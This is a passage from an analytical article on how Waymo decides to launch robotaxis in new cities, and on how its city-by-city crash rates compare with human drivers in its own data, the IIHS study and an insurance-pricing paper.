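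Several of the criteria apply directly to junctions and pedestrians. For collision avoidance, Waymo simulates conflicts that somebody else starts, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, and compares the robotaxi with a model of a sober human driver who is already looking in the right direction. The model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". If it hit the pedestrian in 60 of 1,000 versions of a scene and the robotaxi did so in 45, the robotaxi would beat the benchmark, which is stricter than the average driver. Waymo groups the scenes by type and sets a minimum score for each group, so good results with other cars can't make up for bad ones with pedestrians.

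Waymo also forecasts how many crashes of each severity its cars will have per million miles, and compares the forecast with human drivers' crash rates. It bases the forecast on real crashes, near misses and simulated versions of both, from tests and past service, so much of the data behind a new city's forecast comes from other cities.

Another criterion is how much the cars obstruct traffic. Waymo sets target rates for improper stops, for slowing down too much and for strandings, in which staff have to fetch the car. It also measures how long other vehicles are held up, and looks separately at stops near fast roads. Comparing stoppages across cities would require these measurements, which Waymo evidently has.

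Waymo tracks how often testing turns up new kinds of situations in which someone could be seriously injured, to judge how many it has yet to find. Suppose testing in a new city finds twelve in the first month, five in the second and one in the third. The engineers have then probably seen nearly all the dangerous situations that arise in ordinary driving there. But the falling count doesn't account for situations that arise only in snow or at an annual street festival if the cars haven't yet driven in those conditions.

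Waymo reviews encounters with pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected road users as a whole, relying mostly on judgement. The remaining criteria cover traffic law, hacking, equipment failures, software bugs and monitoring after launch.

Favarò and colleagues publish none of the targets. They argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure, and they refer readers to other Waymo papers for how the company sets some of its benchmarks. Their argument is partly fair, because a score on simulated conflicts means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the conflicts were. But without the targets and the scores, outsiders can't tell whether Denver passed easily or narrowly.

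An expert responsible for each method reports the results to a steering committee of senior staff, which recommends a decision to the company's Safety Board. No single criterion has priority, and the board makes an overall judgement without a formula, although single events have been enough to block or restrict a launch.

The board can also approve a deployment with limits, such as excluding dense fog and other difficult conditions, introducing new software gradually, or capping the fleet's mileage. If Waymo expects one injury crash per million miles in a city but the true rate might be three, a cap of 200,000 miles keeps the expected number of injury crashes between 0.2 and 0.6 while the company gathers data on the true rate.

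The board also divides the permitted miles among cities. Favarò and colleagues give the example of two cities with different amounts of rain. The software may be approved for the same range of downpours in both, but Waymo may be less certain about one of them. The researchers say the split doesn't disfavour any city, but it depends on where Waymo knows of limitations or is unsure. Waymo therefore treats some cities as riskier for its software, or at least less well understood. The allotments would be a useful ranking of cities, but Waymo doesn't publish them.

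### The safety case

Waymo uses a safety case to explain why it thinks its cars are safe. *Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, defines this as a formal explanation, with evidence, of how a company decides that its system is safe enough for public roads without a human driver. It works like a legal argument, with a main claim, narrower claims that support it, and evidence for each.

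Waymo (2023) sorts the hazards into three kinds. Architectural hazards come from the car's equipment, such as a failing sensor. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives. Operational hazards come from running the service, including passengers, maintenance and remote assistance.

One of the narrower claims might be that the car yields to pedestrians at Denver crosswalks without signals. The evidence might be simulated tests and several thousand crossings with a specialist aboard. A reviewer would then look for reasons to doubt the claim, for example by asking how many of those crossings happened with snow covering the road markings. If none did, Waymo can collect more evidence, keep the cars off the road in snow, or decide that the risk is small enough to accept.

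According to *Safe to Deploy* (2025), Waymo uses its safety framework to govern daily work and approvals, and its safety case to check that the framework does its job. Crash records after launch then show whether the forecasts made beforehand were right.

The weakness is that Waymo supplies the argument, the evidence and the verdict. The people who write the safety case didn't develop the tests, and another reviewer checks for bias, but all of them work for the company. These checks should catch honest mistakes, such as a test that doesn't cover what its designers think it covers, but they are less likely to help if the whole company is too optimistic about a city or in a hurry to open there.

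### Too few local miles to count crashes

Waymo relies on forecasts because it can't drive enough miles in a new city to measure serious crashes directly. It estimates that human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes causing serious or fatal injuries over the 5.4 million miles Waymo drove in Atlanta, or one per 4.5 million miles.

If robotaxis in a new city averaged one serious crash every 4.5 million miles, the chance of seeing none in n miles would be e^(−n/4,500,000), which falls to 5% at about 13.5 million miles. An operator would need to drive that far without a serious crash to be reasonably confident that its cars were safer than human drivers. Waymo's fleet of nearly 4,000 cars drives a little over 4 million miles a week, or about 1,000 miles a car. At that rate, 100 cars in a new city would need 135 weeks, or more than two and a half years.

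Less serious crashes happen often enough to be more useful. In its latest comparison, Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury crashes over 270 million miles, an 82% reduction. This implies that human drivers would have had about 1,026, or 3.8 per million miles. Ruling out that rate takes about 800,000 miles without an injury crash, which the same 100 cars would drive in eight weeks. But the specialist prevents some of the crashes that Waymo wants to count, so those miles have to be driven without one, after the decision that the test is supposed to inform.

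### Replaying local drives and inventing rare ones

Waymo uses simulation to count the crashes that its safety drivers prevented. Suppose a car is approaching a crosswalk in Denver at 25 miles an hour when a man steps out 18 metres ahead, and the safety driver brakes. Engineers can replay the recording and simulate what the software would have done without the takeover. If the software would have stopped the car in 14.5 metres, 3.5 metres short of the man, the takeover wasn't needed to avoid a collision.

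They can also change the scene. If the man steps out half a second later, the car is only 12.4 metres away and hits him at about 12 miles an hour. If it had slowed to 20 miles an hour on its approach, it would have stopped with 2 metres to spare. They can create hundreds of tests from a single recorded moment and use them to judge whether the car should approach this crosswalk more slowly.

The pedestrian in the recording was reacting to a car that braked hard, so the simulator has to estimate what he would have done if the car had braked later. Waymo's forecast for pedestrians in a new city therefore depends partly on its model of how pedestrians there behave, which is what the company wants to learn.

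Replays also cover only what the cars have recorded, and a few months of driving may include no flood, street parade or power cut. Since February 2026 Waymo has used the Waymo World Model to generate such scenes. A world model is a neural network that takes a scene and the car's next action and generates what the sensors would record next. Waymo's is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates video worlds a user can move around in. Waymo's model produces lidar readings as well as camera images, and it can turn a dashcam or phone clip into a simulation. Engineers can change how the car drives, rearrange the road and the traffic, or describe the conditions they want in words, such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo has also simulated tornadoes and an elephant.

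A simulated scene can reveal a fault, but it can't show how often the fault will matter. If a car drives into floodwater in a tenth of simulated floods, the danger is far greater in a city that floods every spring than in one that floods once a decade. Operators have to get that frequency from weather records and local driving. The network that generates simulated pedestrians learned how people move from existing video, so a simulated crosswalk in Madrid may look right while its pedestrians wait and walk like those in the training footage.

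### Wayve and cities without preparation

Wayve, a British company, hopes to avoid much of this preparation. It trains one neural network to turn sensor data into driving decisions, without depending on a detailed map of each city. It wants the system to drive in places where it has had no training, though the company says it still needs local recordings where traffic is very different.

In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, criticised rivals' growing reliance on single "end-to-end" networks. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," he said, adding that a car has no refresh button. Waymo has an interest in this argument because it has spent years and a great deal of money on maps, several kinds of sensor and staged testing. The argument still has some merit, because a single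 network may adapt better to an unfamiliar street but be harder to check.

The two companies can also mean different things by saying a system can drive in a new city. Wayve sells its software to carmakers for vehicles with a human driver, who can correct its mistakes. If the software needs correcting once every 500 miles in an unfamiliar city, a driver might find it quite good. A robotaxi with the same record, driving 1,000 miles a week, would make a mistake every three or four days with nobody at the wheel. A day of smooth driving in a new city is impressive evidence that the software transfers, but it gives almost no indication of whether the car could operate without a driver.

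### Why takeover counts don't rank cities

The best-known public figures from test driving are in California's disengagement reports. A disengagement happens when a test car leaves self-driving mode because the system has failed or the safety driver has to take control to stay safe. For years, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies with testing permits to report every disengagement and the miles they had driven. It is tempting to rank companies by miles driven per disengagement.

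The table is misleading because companies choose where to test. Suppose Company B's software needs half as many takeovers as Company A's both on suburban roads and downtown, but A tests mostly in the suburbs and B mostly downtown.

| | Suburban miles | Suburban takeovers | Downtown miles | Downtown takeovers | Takeovers per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 10 | 19 |
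| Company B | 20,000 | 1 | 80,000 | 40 | 41 |

B's software performs twice as well on both kinds of road, but its overall rate is more than twice as bad. A company that seeks out hard junctions, which is the sensible way to test, will look worse than one that tests on empty roads.

Companies also have some freedom over which takeovers to count. When a safety driver takes over out of caution, the company has to decide whether safety required it, perhaps by replaying the moment in simulation as in the Denver example. Two companies could honestly treat the same event differently. Publishing a ranking could even make testing more dangerous if it led safety drivers to wait a little longer before grabbing the wheel.

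The reports are even less useful for comparing cities. They recorded the type of road, such as a street or freeway, but not the city, and they covered only California, so they can't be used to compare San Francisco with Phoenix or Dallas. They also exclude public rides given under a deployment permit, which now account for most of Waymo's driving.

### Calls for help

Once the safety driver is gone, requests for remote assistance could replace disengagements as a measure of how difficult a city is. Waymo doesn't publish the number of requests per thousand miles in each city, which would show where the software most often needs help.

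In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides, asked Waymo and Cruise (General Motors' robotaxi company, which has since closed) how often their driverless cars had stopped unexpectedly in San Francisco, why they had stopped, and how remote staff helped to move cars that were blocking traffic. The questions appear alongside the City & County of San Francisco's presentation *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), which argued that letting the two companies expand at their own discretion did not serve public safety.

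Even a full set of figures would need careful reading. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in driverless cars, says that the cars often don't recognise that they are in trouble and so don't ask for help. "This technology struggles to know when it's in a novel situation," he told the New York Times, in an article that The Star carried as *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*. If he is right, requests reflect only the difficulties that the software notices, so a city with few requests might be easy, or it might be strange in ways the software fails to detect.

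The number of requests for help also depends on how confident the software must be to proceed on its own. If an update raises that threshold for parked trucks from 90% to 95%, requests will rise in every city even if the streets haven't changed. A fair comparison would use the same software in each city over the same weeks and count strandings and blocked lanes as well as requests.

### Does the software carry over?

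Franklin Trujillo, who leads Waymo's expansion into new cities, told the New York Times that software the company develops in one place increasingly works in the next without retraining. Waymo made a similar claim in November 2025, saying it has fewer local quirks to deal with in each new city.

The pace of Waymo's launches suggests that it doesn't need a separate version of its software for each city. Its cars drove in San Francisco for about three years before employees could ride without a driver, but for less than a year in Denver. In November 2025, Waymo announced driverless operations in five cities within weeks of one another.

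Launches might also speed up for other reasons. Waymo has more money, cars and staff than it had in 2019, and it has practised setting up depots and working with local officials. It may also have been choosing cities that suit it. Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando and Tampa are warm and spread out, with many wide, fast roads, which makes them more like Phoenix than Manhattan. Denver is a better test because of its winters. Waymo sent cars there with its newest driving system, which it said its engineers had designed for harsher climates, so it may have spent some of its time in Denver testing the new equipment rather than learning the city.

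Even when Waymo enters a city "without retraining," it maps the city, tests with specialists, and refines the software for local conditions when it finds a need. It also feeds the recordings into regular software updates. By the time the specialists leave, the general software may have learned from several months of local driving, so a city that gets the same software as everywhere else may still have needed its own data.

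Sandy Karp, a Waymo spokesperson, said the rate of edge cases, the industry's term for situations the system was not prepared for, was falling as the company expands, but gave the Times no figures. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, questions what the company counts as an edge case. Crowds of tens of thousands at a marathon or festival are normal in a big city, Raifman says, even if they are unusual for the software. A test period of a few months may include only one or two such events, and the employees riding at that stage may be nowhere near them.

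Waymo could settle much of this by publishing two numbers for each city. The first is how often specialists took over during, say, the first 10,000 miles, before any local recordings had gone into the software. If the claim is right, that rate should fall from one new city to the next, after allowing for harder streets. The second is the number of strandings per thousand trips in the months after launch. Waymo probably has both numbers already, since it compares each city with its baseline and sets targets for strandings.

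The cities Waymo is preparing to enter in the next few years, including Madrid and Toronto, will be a harder test than those in Texas and Florida. Waymo expects its first Toronto riders in 2028, about two years after announcing the plan, compared with one year in Denver. Canadian rules and the need for new depots could explain the extra year, but so could snow. Data on how often safety drivers take over during the first 10,000 miles in Toronto would help distinguish between these explanations.

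## Crash rates compared city by city

Waymo publishes how often its cars crash when operating without safety drivers, but not how often safety drivers take over in each city. The crash figures cover five cities, enough for a first check on whether robotaxis crash more in some places than in others. Comparing those rates with human drivers' is harder because nobody has a complete count of human crashes.

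### From crash reports to a rate

The crash counts come from the Standing General Order (SGO), a federal order that has required operators since 2021 to report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. NHTSA mainly wanted to find defects, so for the first four years operators had to report almost any contact. In one reported incident, a car scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot.

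In June 2025, NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting robotaxi crashes. Operators now report a crash without injuries only if the damage exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the robotaxi struck something. For example, an operator must report a crash in which its robotaxi backs into a parked car and does $400 of damage, but not one in which a human driver backs into the robotaxi and does the same damage. No database of human crashes has a rule like this, so Waymo (2025) stopped comparing its minor crashes with human ones. Operators must still report every crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag, so the change doesn't affect those counts.

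Converting these counts to crashes per million miles, which researchers call incidents per million miles (IPMM), takes mileage data that the SGO doesn't require operators to report. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless miles, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*.

To compare human drivers with robotaxis, researchers have to count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits another car after 100 miles has the same record as either driver, but it would look twice as dangerous compared with a rate of one crash per 200 miles. Police-reported crashes in 2022 involved 1.8 vehicles on average. Waymo calculates that the national rate that year was 1.9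 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles.

### The human benchmark

Waymo's researchers estimate the human benchmark, the crash rate of local drivers, from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties Waymo serves. They leave out freeways and count only passenger vehicles. They then make two adjustments that greatly affect the results.

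The first adjustment is for crashes that are never reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the recorded rate is divided by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without this correction, Waymo's Phoenix benchmark of 1.95 injury crashes per million miles would be about 1.33, and the company's reduction would be 58% instead of 71% there and 49% instead of 65% in Los Angeles. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries.

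The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo accepts that the true share may vary from place to place. If people in San Francisco report more of their minor injuries than people in Phoenix do, applying the same correction to both cities will make San Francisco look more dangerous relative to Phoenix than it is.

The second adjustment is for where Waymo drives. Its cars go where passengers want to go, mostly in dense areas where human drivers also crash more. To allow for this, a method that Chen and colleagues published in 2024 divides a city into cells of about half a square mile, finds the human crash rate in each, and averages the rates, weighting each by Waymo's miles in that cell.

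Waymo's benchmark weights human crash rates by where its own cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2, or 2.8. If Waymo does three-fifths of its driving downtown, its benchmark is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2, or 4.4. When Waymo adopted this weighting in October 2024, its combined benchmark for injury crashes rose by 29%, from 2.97 to 3.84, and the one for airbag crashes rose by 18%.

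This is fairer to Waymo, but the benchmark reflects the streets its cars use rather than the whole city. Adding quiet suburbs to the service area could lower the benchmark even if downtown stayed as dangerous as before. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had unified its San Francisco Bay Area service area and begun airport service since its previous analysis. Waymo's San Francisco benchmark therefore probably covers a different mix of streets than it did a few years ago.

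The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. CleanTechnica suggests that Waymo's figures might look less impressive beside those for new cars with modern driver assistance. The difference appears small in insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers in general, and 86% fewer than people driving recent models.

### Waymo's injury crashes in five cities

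The table shows Waymo's rates, through June 2026, for crashes that injured anyone inside or outside the car, regardless of fault. The crash counts are calculated from the published rates and miles. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals for the true rates, based on those counts.

| City | Rider-only miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | 95% range | Human benchmark | Reduction |
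|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 52 | 0.56 | 0.42–0.74 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 55 | 0.67 | 0.50–0.87 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 58 | 0.86 | 0.66–1.12 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 11 | 0.52 | 0.26–0.93 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 7 | 0.81 | 0.33–1.67 | 6.44 | 87% |

The human benchmark for injury crashes per mile is 3.4 times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's rate is only 1.2 times as high, and even that difference may be chance. With 55 crashes in one city and 52 in the other, the standard error of the log of the ratio is √(1/55 + 1/52), or about 0.19. This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.75, so Waymo's cars may have anywhere from 20% fewer to 75% more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix. The human ratio of 3.4 is far outside that range.

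The five rates are also consistent with every city having the same rate. If the true rate were 0.67 everywhere, chance alone would produce differences at least this large nearly one time in five. The clearest gap is between Los Angeles and Phoenix, with a ratio of 1.5 (range about 1.05 to 2.2). But with ten possible pairs of cities, the clearest gap will often look significant by chance.

Los Angeles is the hardest of the five cities by both measures, with the highest robotaxi crash rate and the smallest improvement over local drivers. San Francisco has a stronger reputation for difficulty, but its crash rate is in the middle and its improvement over local drivers is the largest.

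The ranking of cities by human drivers' crash rates also depends on the kind of crash. San Francisco's human rate is 3.9 times Phoenix's for serious injuries but only 1.5 times for crashes that set off an airbag, probably because San Francisco has more people on foot, and a car that hits a pedestrian at low speed often causes an injury without setting off an airbag. Waymo's airbag rates vary little, from 0.23 in Atlanta to 0.32 in San Francisco. Its serious-injury rates imply about three such crashes in 271 million miles, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. Three crashes are enough to show a large improvement on human drivers but too few to rank cities.

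There are several possible reasons why Waymo's crash rates vary less than human drivers'. The software may be good at the things that make dense streets dangerous for them, such as watching a crosswalk and oncoming traffic at once. Many of the remaining crashes may be other drivers hitting Waymo's cars, which could happen on any street. Or the cars may avoid crashes in San Francisco by stopping more often. Crash rates don't show which of these explanations are right.

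### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, approached unreported crashes from the other side. Instead of adding estimated crashes to the human total, they removed robotaxi crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported. For each one they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. They narrowed the reports down as follows:

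1. They started with 1,692 SGO records from July 2021 to December 2024. Operators often file several reports on one crash, and removing the duplicates left 977 incidents.
2. They removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or weren't really crashes, such as running over small debris. Two more had too little information, which left 736.
3. They read the description of each incident and judged 80 reportable and 79 possibly reportable. They kept both groups, 159 crashes in all, or 22% of the 736.
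4. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these, and 64 of the 89 happened with no human driver in the car.

The analysis divided the 64 crashes by Waymo's 50 million driverless miles and compared the resulting crash rate with the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference, all reportable crashes | Difference, injury crashes only |
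|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower | 81% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower | 78% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower | 76% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher | Waymo had none |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower | 81% lower |

The Austin figure means very little because it comes from only two crashes in about 555,000 miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate. IIHS's own summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also warns that the Austin sample was small.

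The overall result depends on how the researchers treated doubtful cases. Of the 64 crashes, 39 were only possibly reportable. Without them, Waymo's rate would be 0.50 and its reduction 88% instead of 68%. Teoh and colleagues included them to avoid biasing the result in the robotaxis' favor.

They also checked their judgements against the SGO reports, some of which mention police involvement. This was true of 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest, and they concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. But they rejected so many crashes that 16% of them is about 92, more than the roughly 87 with police involvement among those they kept. Altogether about 179 reports mentioned the police, but the researchers counted only 159 crashes. Police may well attend minor robotaxi crashes that they would ignore if a person were driving, so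 the count may still be fair, but this check doesn't show that it is too high.

About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. A car with a human driver always has someone inside who could be hurt, so part of Waymo's reduction in injuries comes from carrying fewer people. In the IIHS data, 81% of the crashes with an empty Waymo involved only property damage, compared with 55% of those with passengers. Waymo replies that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injuries, and that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car. This suggests that empty cars account for only a small part of the reduction in injuries.

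A difference in time of day probably makes Waymo look worse in this comparison. About 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, and human crash rates are generally higher late at night. Neither Waymo nor IIHS could adjust for this because the official mileage estimates don't separate day from night.

### Why the two sources disagree on San Francisco

Waymo reports a 90% crash reduction in San Francisco, the largest among its three biggest markets. IIHS found a 35% reduction there, its smallest. Human drivers crash 3.4 times as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix by Waymo's benchmark, but about half as often by IIHS's figures. Waymo said the IIHS study confirmed its earlier analyses, which is true of the overall result but not of San Francisco.

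Road types explain little, because both sources exclude freeways. However, IIHS had to identify some California freeways by road name, which can be misleading. For example, State Route 1 runs through San Francisco along 19th Avenue, an ordinary street with traffic lights. If the researchers mistook any such street for a freeway, they would have removed its crashes but kept its miles, making human drivers look safer.

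IIHS's data stop at the end of 2024, when Waymo had driven 16 million miles in San Francisco, while Waymo's own figures cover 82 million. Four-fifths of those 82 million miles came later, when the software may have been better. IIHS's figures show Waymo's rate in San Francisco falling from 2.44 in 2023 to 1.41 in 2024, but the 2023 rate is based on only six crashes.

The human rate in San Francisco also fell between those years, from 2.72 to 2.03. Police recorded only 4% fewer crashes, but the official estimate of miles driven rose 29%. In Phoenix the estimate fell 18%, which raised the human rate there. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error in the data or a change in how the states report mileage. If San Francisco's mileage had stayed at its 2023 level, Waymo's reduction would have been 41% instead of 35%, so the mileage change explains only a little of the disagreement.

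The kind of crash counted matters much more, because IIHS's headline figure includes crashes in which nobody was hurt, while Waymo's 90% covers only injury crashes. When IIHS counts only injury crashes, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco rises to 76%, close to the figures for Los Angeles and Phoenix. That estimate is based on only five crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 43% to 92%, which includes Waymo's 90%.

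Waymo's apparent weakness in San Francisco therefore comes entirely from the other 20 crashes. Its rate for these is 1.25 per million miles, about 12% higher than the human rate of 1.12. But the human rate for such crashes in Phoenix is 3.28, almost three times as high, although the two cities' human injury rates are nearly the same. San Francisco drivers are unlikely to be that much better than Phoenix drivers at avoiding only the crashes that hurt no one.

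Police practice is the more likely explanation. According to Waymo's release notes, police data in California systematically leaves out crashes that only damage property. Arizona also requires drivers to report damage above $300, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas. In IIHS's figures, 53% of the human-driver crashes that police recorded in the San Francisco area involved an injury, against 44% in Los Angeles and 29% in Phoenix. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* also suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain the San Francisco result.

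The injury shares give a rough idea of how much this matters. If San Francisco's police recorded harmless crashes as often as those in Los Angeles, relative to injury crashes, the human rate would be about 2.9 and Waymo's reduction 47%. If they recorded them as often as police in Phoenix, the human rate would be 4.4 and the reduction 64%. These figures may be too high, since a city with more pedestrians will have a higher share of injury crashes even if its police record every crash.

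The last difference is the area each benchmark covers. Waymo drove mostly within the city of San Francisco during the study, but IIHS compared it with drivers across the urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's benchmark covers the counties Waymo serves and gives more weight to the busiest cells.

Waymo's and IIHS's injury rates for human drivers are easier to compare without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Without it, Waymo's benchmark is 1.33 in Phoenix, the same as IIHS's figure, and 1.69 in Los Angeles, against IIHS's 1.73. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 4.56, which is 3.6 times IIHS's 1.27. The close agreement in Phoenix and Los Angeles may be partly luck, since Waymo's figures include the reweighting and IIHS's don't, and the two sources differ by a factor of 1.6 in Austin. But the large gap in San Francisco strongly suggests that the choice of streets matters most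 there.

The table shows how Waymo's reduction in San Francisco changes as the choices change.

| Comparison in San Francisco | Waymo's rate | Human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, all reportable crashes | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% |
| IIHS, injury crashes only | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% |
| Waymo's injury rate, IIHS's human rate | 0.67 | 1.27 | 47% |
| Waymo's injury rate and benchmark, without the correction for unreported crashes | 0.67 | 4.56 | 85% |
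| Waymo's injury rate and benchmark, with the correction | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

Waymo's injury crash rate is twice as high by its own count as by IIHS's, partly because Waymo includes people who complained of pain and then left, whom IIHS generally excluded. The 47% in the third row compares Waymo's broader count with only the human crashes that police recorded, so it makes Waymo look worse than it should.

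Waymo's benchmark is better for judging whether its cars are safer than human drivers on the same streets, because the crash rate in an outer suburb is a poor guide to the rate downtown. But it requires the number of miles people drive in each half-square-mile cell, and mileage on small streets is usually an estimate. If the estimate for downtown San Francisco is too low, the benchmark crash rate will be too high. The reduction in injury crashes there is probably at least as large as IIHS's 76%, but the 90% figure depends on estimates that outsiders can't easily check.

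The two sources' figures are much closer for robotaxis than for human drivers. Waymo's cars crashed 1.2 times as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix by Waymo's count of injury crashes, and 1.4 times as often by IIHS's count of reportable crashes. Neither difference between the cities is statistically clear. The crash rates of Waymo's cars are more reliable evidence of which cities are hard for robotaxis than their percentage improvement over human drivers, because most of the uncertainty is in the human rates.

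### Minor crashes vary more

Injury crashes are too rare to show modest differences between cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) examines how an insurer should price cover for robotaxis in a city where they have hardly driven. It uses all 648 crashes that Waymo reported under the SGO in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026.

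| City | Reported crashes | Jang's rate per million miles | Rate with miles divided by recent driving | Weight on the city's own record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.90 | 3.8 | 0.46 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 6.98 | 7.0 | 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.23 | 5.5 | 0.32 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.15 | 6.6 | 0.12 |

Jang estimated that Waymo drove 116 million miles in the four cities during those months and split them among the cities according to each city's share of all the miles the company had driven by the end of 2025. This gives too many miles to Phoenix, where the service is oldest, and too few to Austin, where it is newest. The fourth column instead uses each city's share of Waymo's driving from the start of 2025 to June 2026, which is closer to the right period. Austin's rate then falls by a third, and the highest city rate is 1.8 times the lowest instead of 3.5 times.

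San Francisco still has 1.8 times as many reported crashes per mile as Phoenix. This difference is very unlikely to be chance, given 254 crashes in San Francisco and 134 in Phoenix. Most of these crashes are minor. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported crashes across all its cities, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour. The pattern fits the geometry of intersections, which produces more conflicts downtown but at lower speeds.

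### Carrying a record to a new city

Insurers have long used credibility theory to decide how much to trust a short record. The method takes a weighted average of a city's own crash rate and the rate for all cities. The weight on the city's own rate is w/(w + K), where w is the number of miles driven there. K is the variance in crash rates within a city, from one period or software version to another, divided by the variance between cities.

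Jang's weights imply that K is about 56 million miles, which is how far Waymo has to drive in a city before that city's own crash rate counts as much as the four-city average of 5.59. Phoenix has a weight of 0.455, so its rate of 2.90 becomes 0.455 × 2.90 + 0.545 × 5.59, or 4.37. Austin's rate of 10.15 becomes 6.12. A new city with 1 million miles would get a weight of less than 2%, so its insurer would rely almost entirely on data from other cities.

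Jang tested how well one city's crashes can be predicted from those in other cities by leaving out each of the four cities in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Each model's score was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual number of crashes, so scores nearer zero are better. A model that assumed the same rate everywhere scored −133 over the four cities, mostly because it predicted far too many crashes in Phoenix. Models that allowed each city its own rate scored between −28 and −30. They also had no crash data from the omitted city, so they probably did better mainly because they allowed for a wider range of outcomes, not because they could predict which city would have a higher crash rate.

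A more ambitious approach borrows most from the most similar cities. Jang divided seven cities into 5,239 cells and described each by its junctions, traffic signals, population, land use, fatal crashes and the share of people who walk or cycle to work. Jang then trained a neural network to place cells with similar human crash rates close together. On the resulting similarity scale, where 1 means identical, Boston scores 0.87 with San Francisco, and Denver scores about 0.75 with both Phoenix and Austin.

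These groupings didn't improve the predictions, though they look sensible. The model that used them scored −30.2, slightly worse than the −28.2 of the model that treated every city as equally similar. For example, Phoenix and Austin are the most similar pair Jang reports, at 0.91, yet Austin's crash rate is 3.5 times Phoenix's by Jang's figures and 1.7 times when the miles are divided differently.

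Four cities are too few to tell whether similarity has no benefit or the benefit is just hard to detect. In Jang's simulations, about twelve cities with 40 crashes each would give an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, if there is one. At the average crash rate, a city reaches 40 crashes after about 7 million miles. Waymo already carries passengers in 15 cities, so such a test may soon be possible, though Waymo publishes benchmark comparisons only for the five where it has driven enough miles.

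Jang also forecast crash rates for three cities before any local driving:

- **Denver:** 0.98 per million miles, with a 95% range of 0.20 to 3.9.
- **Boston:** 1.18, with a range of 0.14 to 8.3.
- **Miami:** 0.68, with a range of 0.05 to 11.3.

The top of Miami's range is about 250 times the bottom, which is too wide for pricing insurance. The central forecasts also look far too low, since even Phoenix had a crash rate of 2.90. The likely cause is that the model estimates a separate effect for each software version, and the forecasts appear to use its baseline. The version that did most of the driving crashes about six times as often as that baseline. Multiplying the forecasts by six gives about 6 for Denver, 7 for Boston and 4 for Miami, in line with the cities already measured. An insurer that relied on the published Denver forecast might charge a sixth of what it should.

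Waymo (2026) first included Atlanta in its safety analysis in June 2026. Waymo's injury crash rate there through June was 0.81, within the range of 0.52 to 0.86 in the four earlier cities. Atlanta's human benchmark is 6.44, more than three times Phoenix's. Seven crashes are too few to be conclusive, but so far Waymo's record in other cities has predicted its injury rate in a new city better than the local drivers' record has.

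That prediction only covers cities like those already in the data. Waymo acknowledges that none of the five cities gets much snow, so neither its crash rates nor the human benchmarks include driving on snow. The first such miles will come from Denver's first winter with paying passengers.

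## Crash types at intersections and with pedestrians

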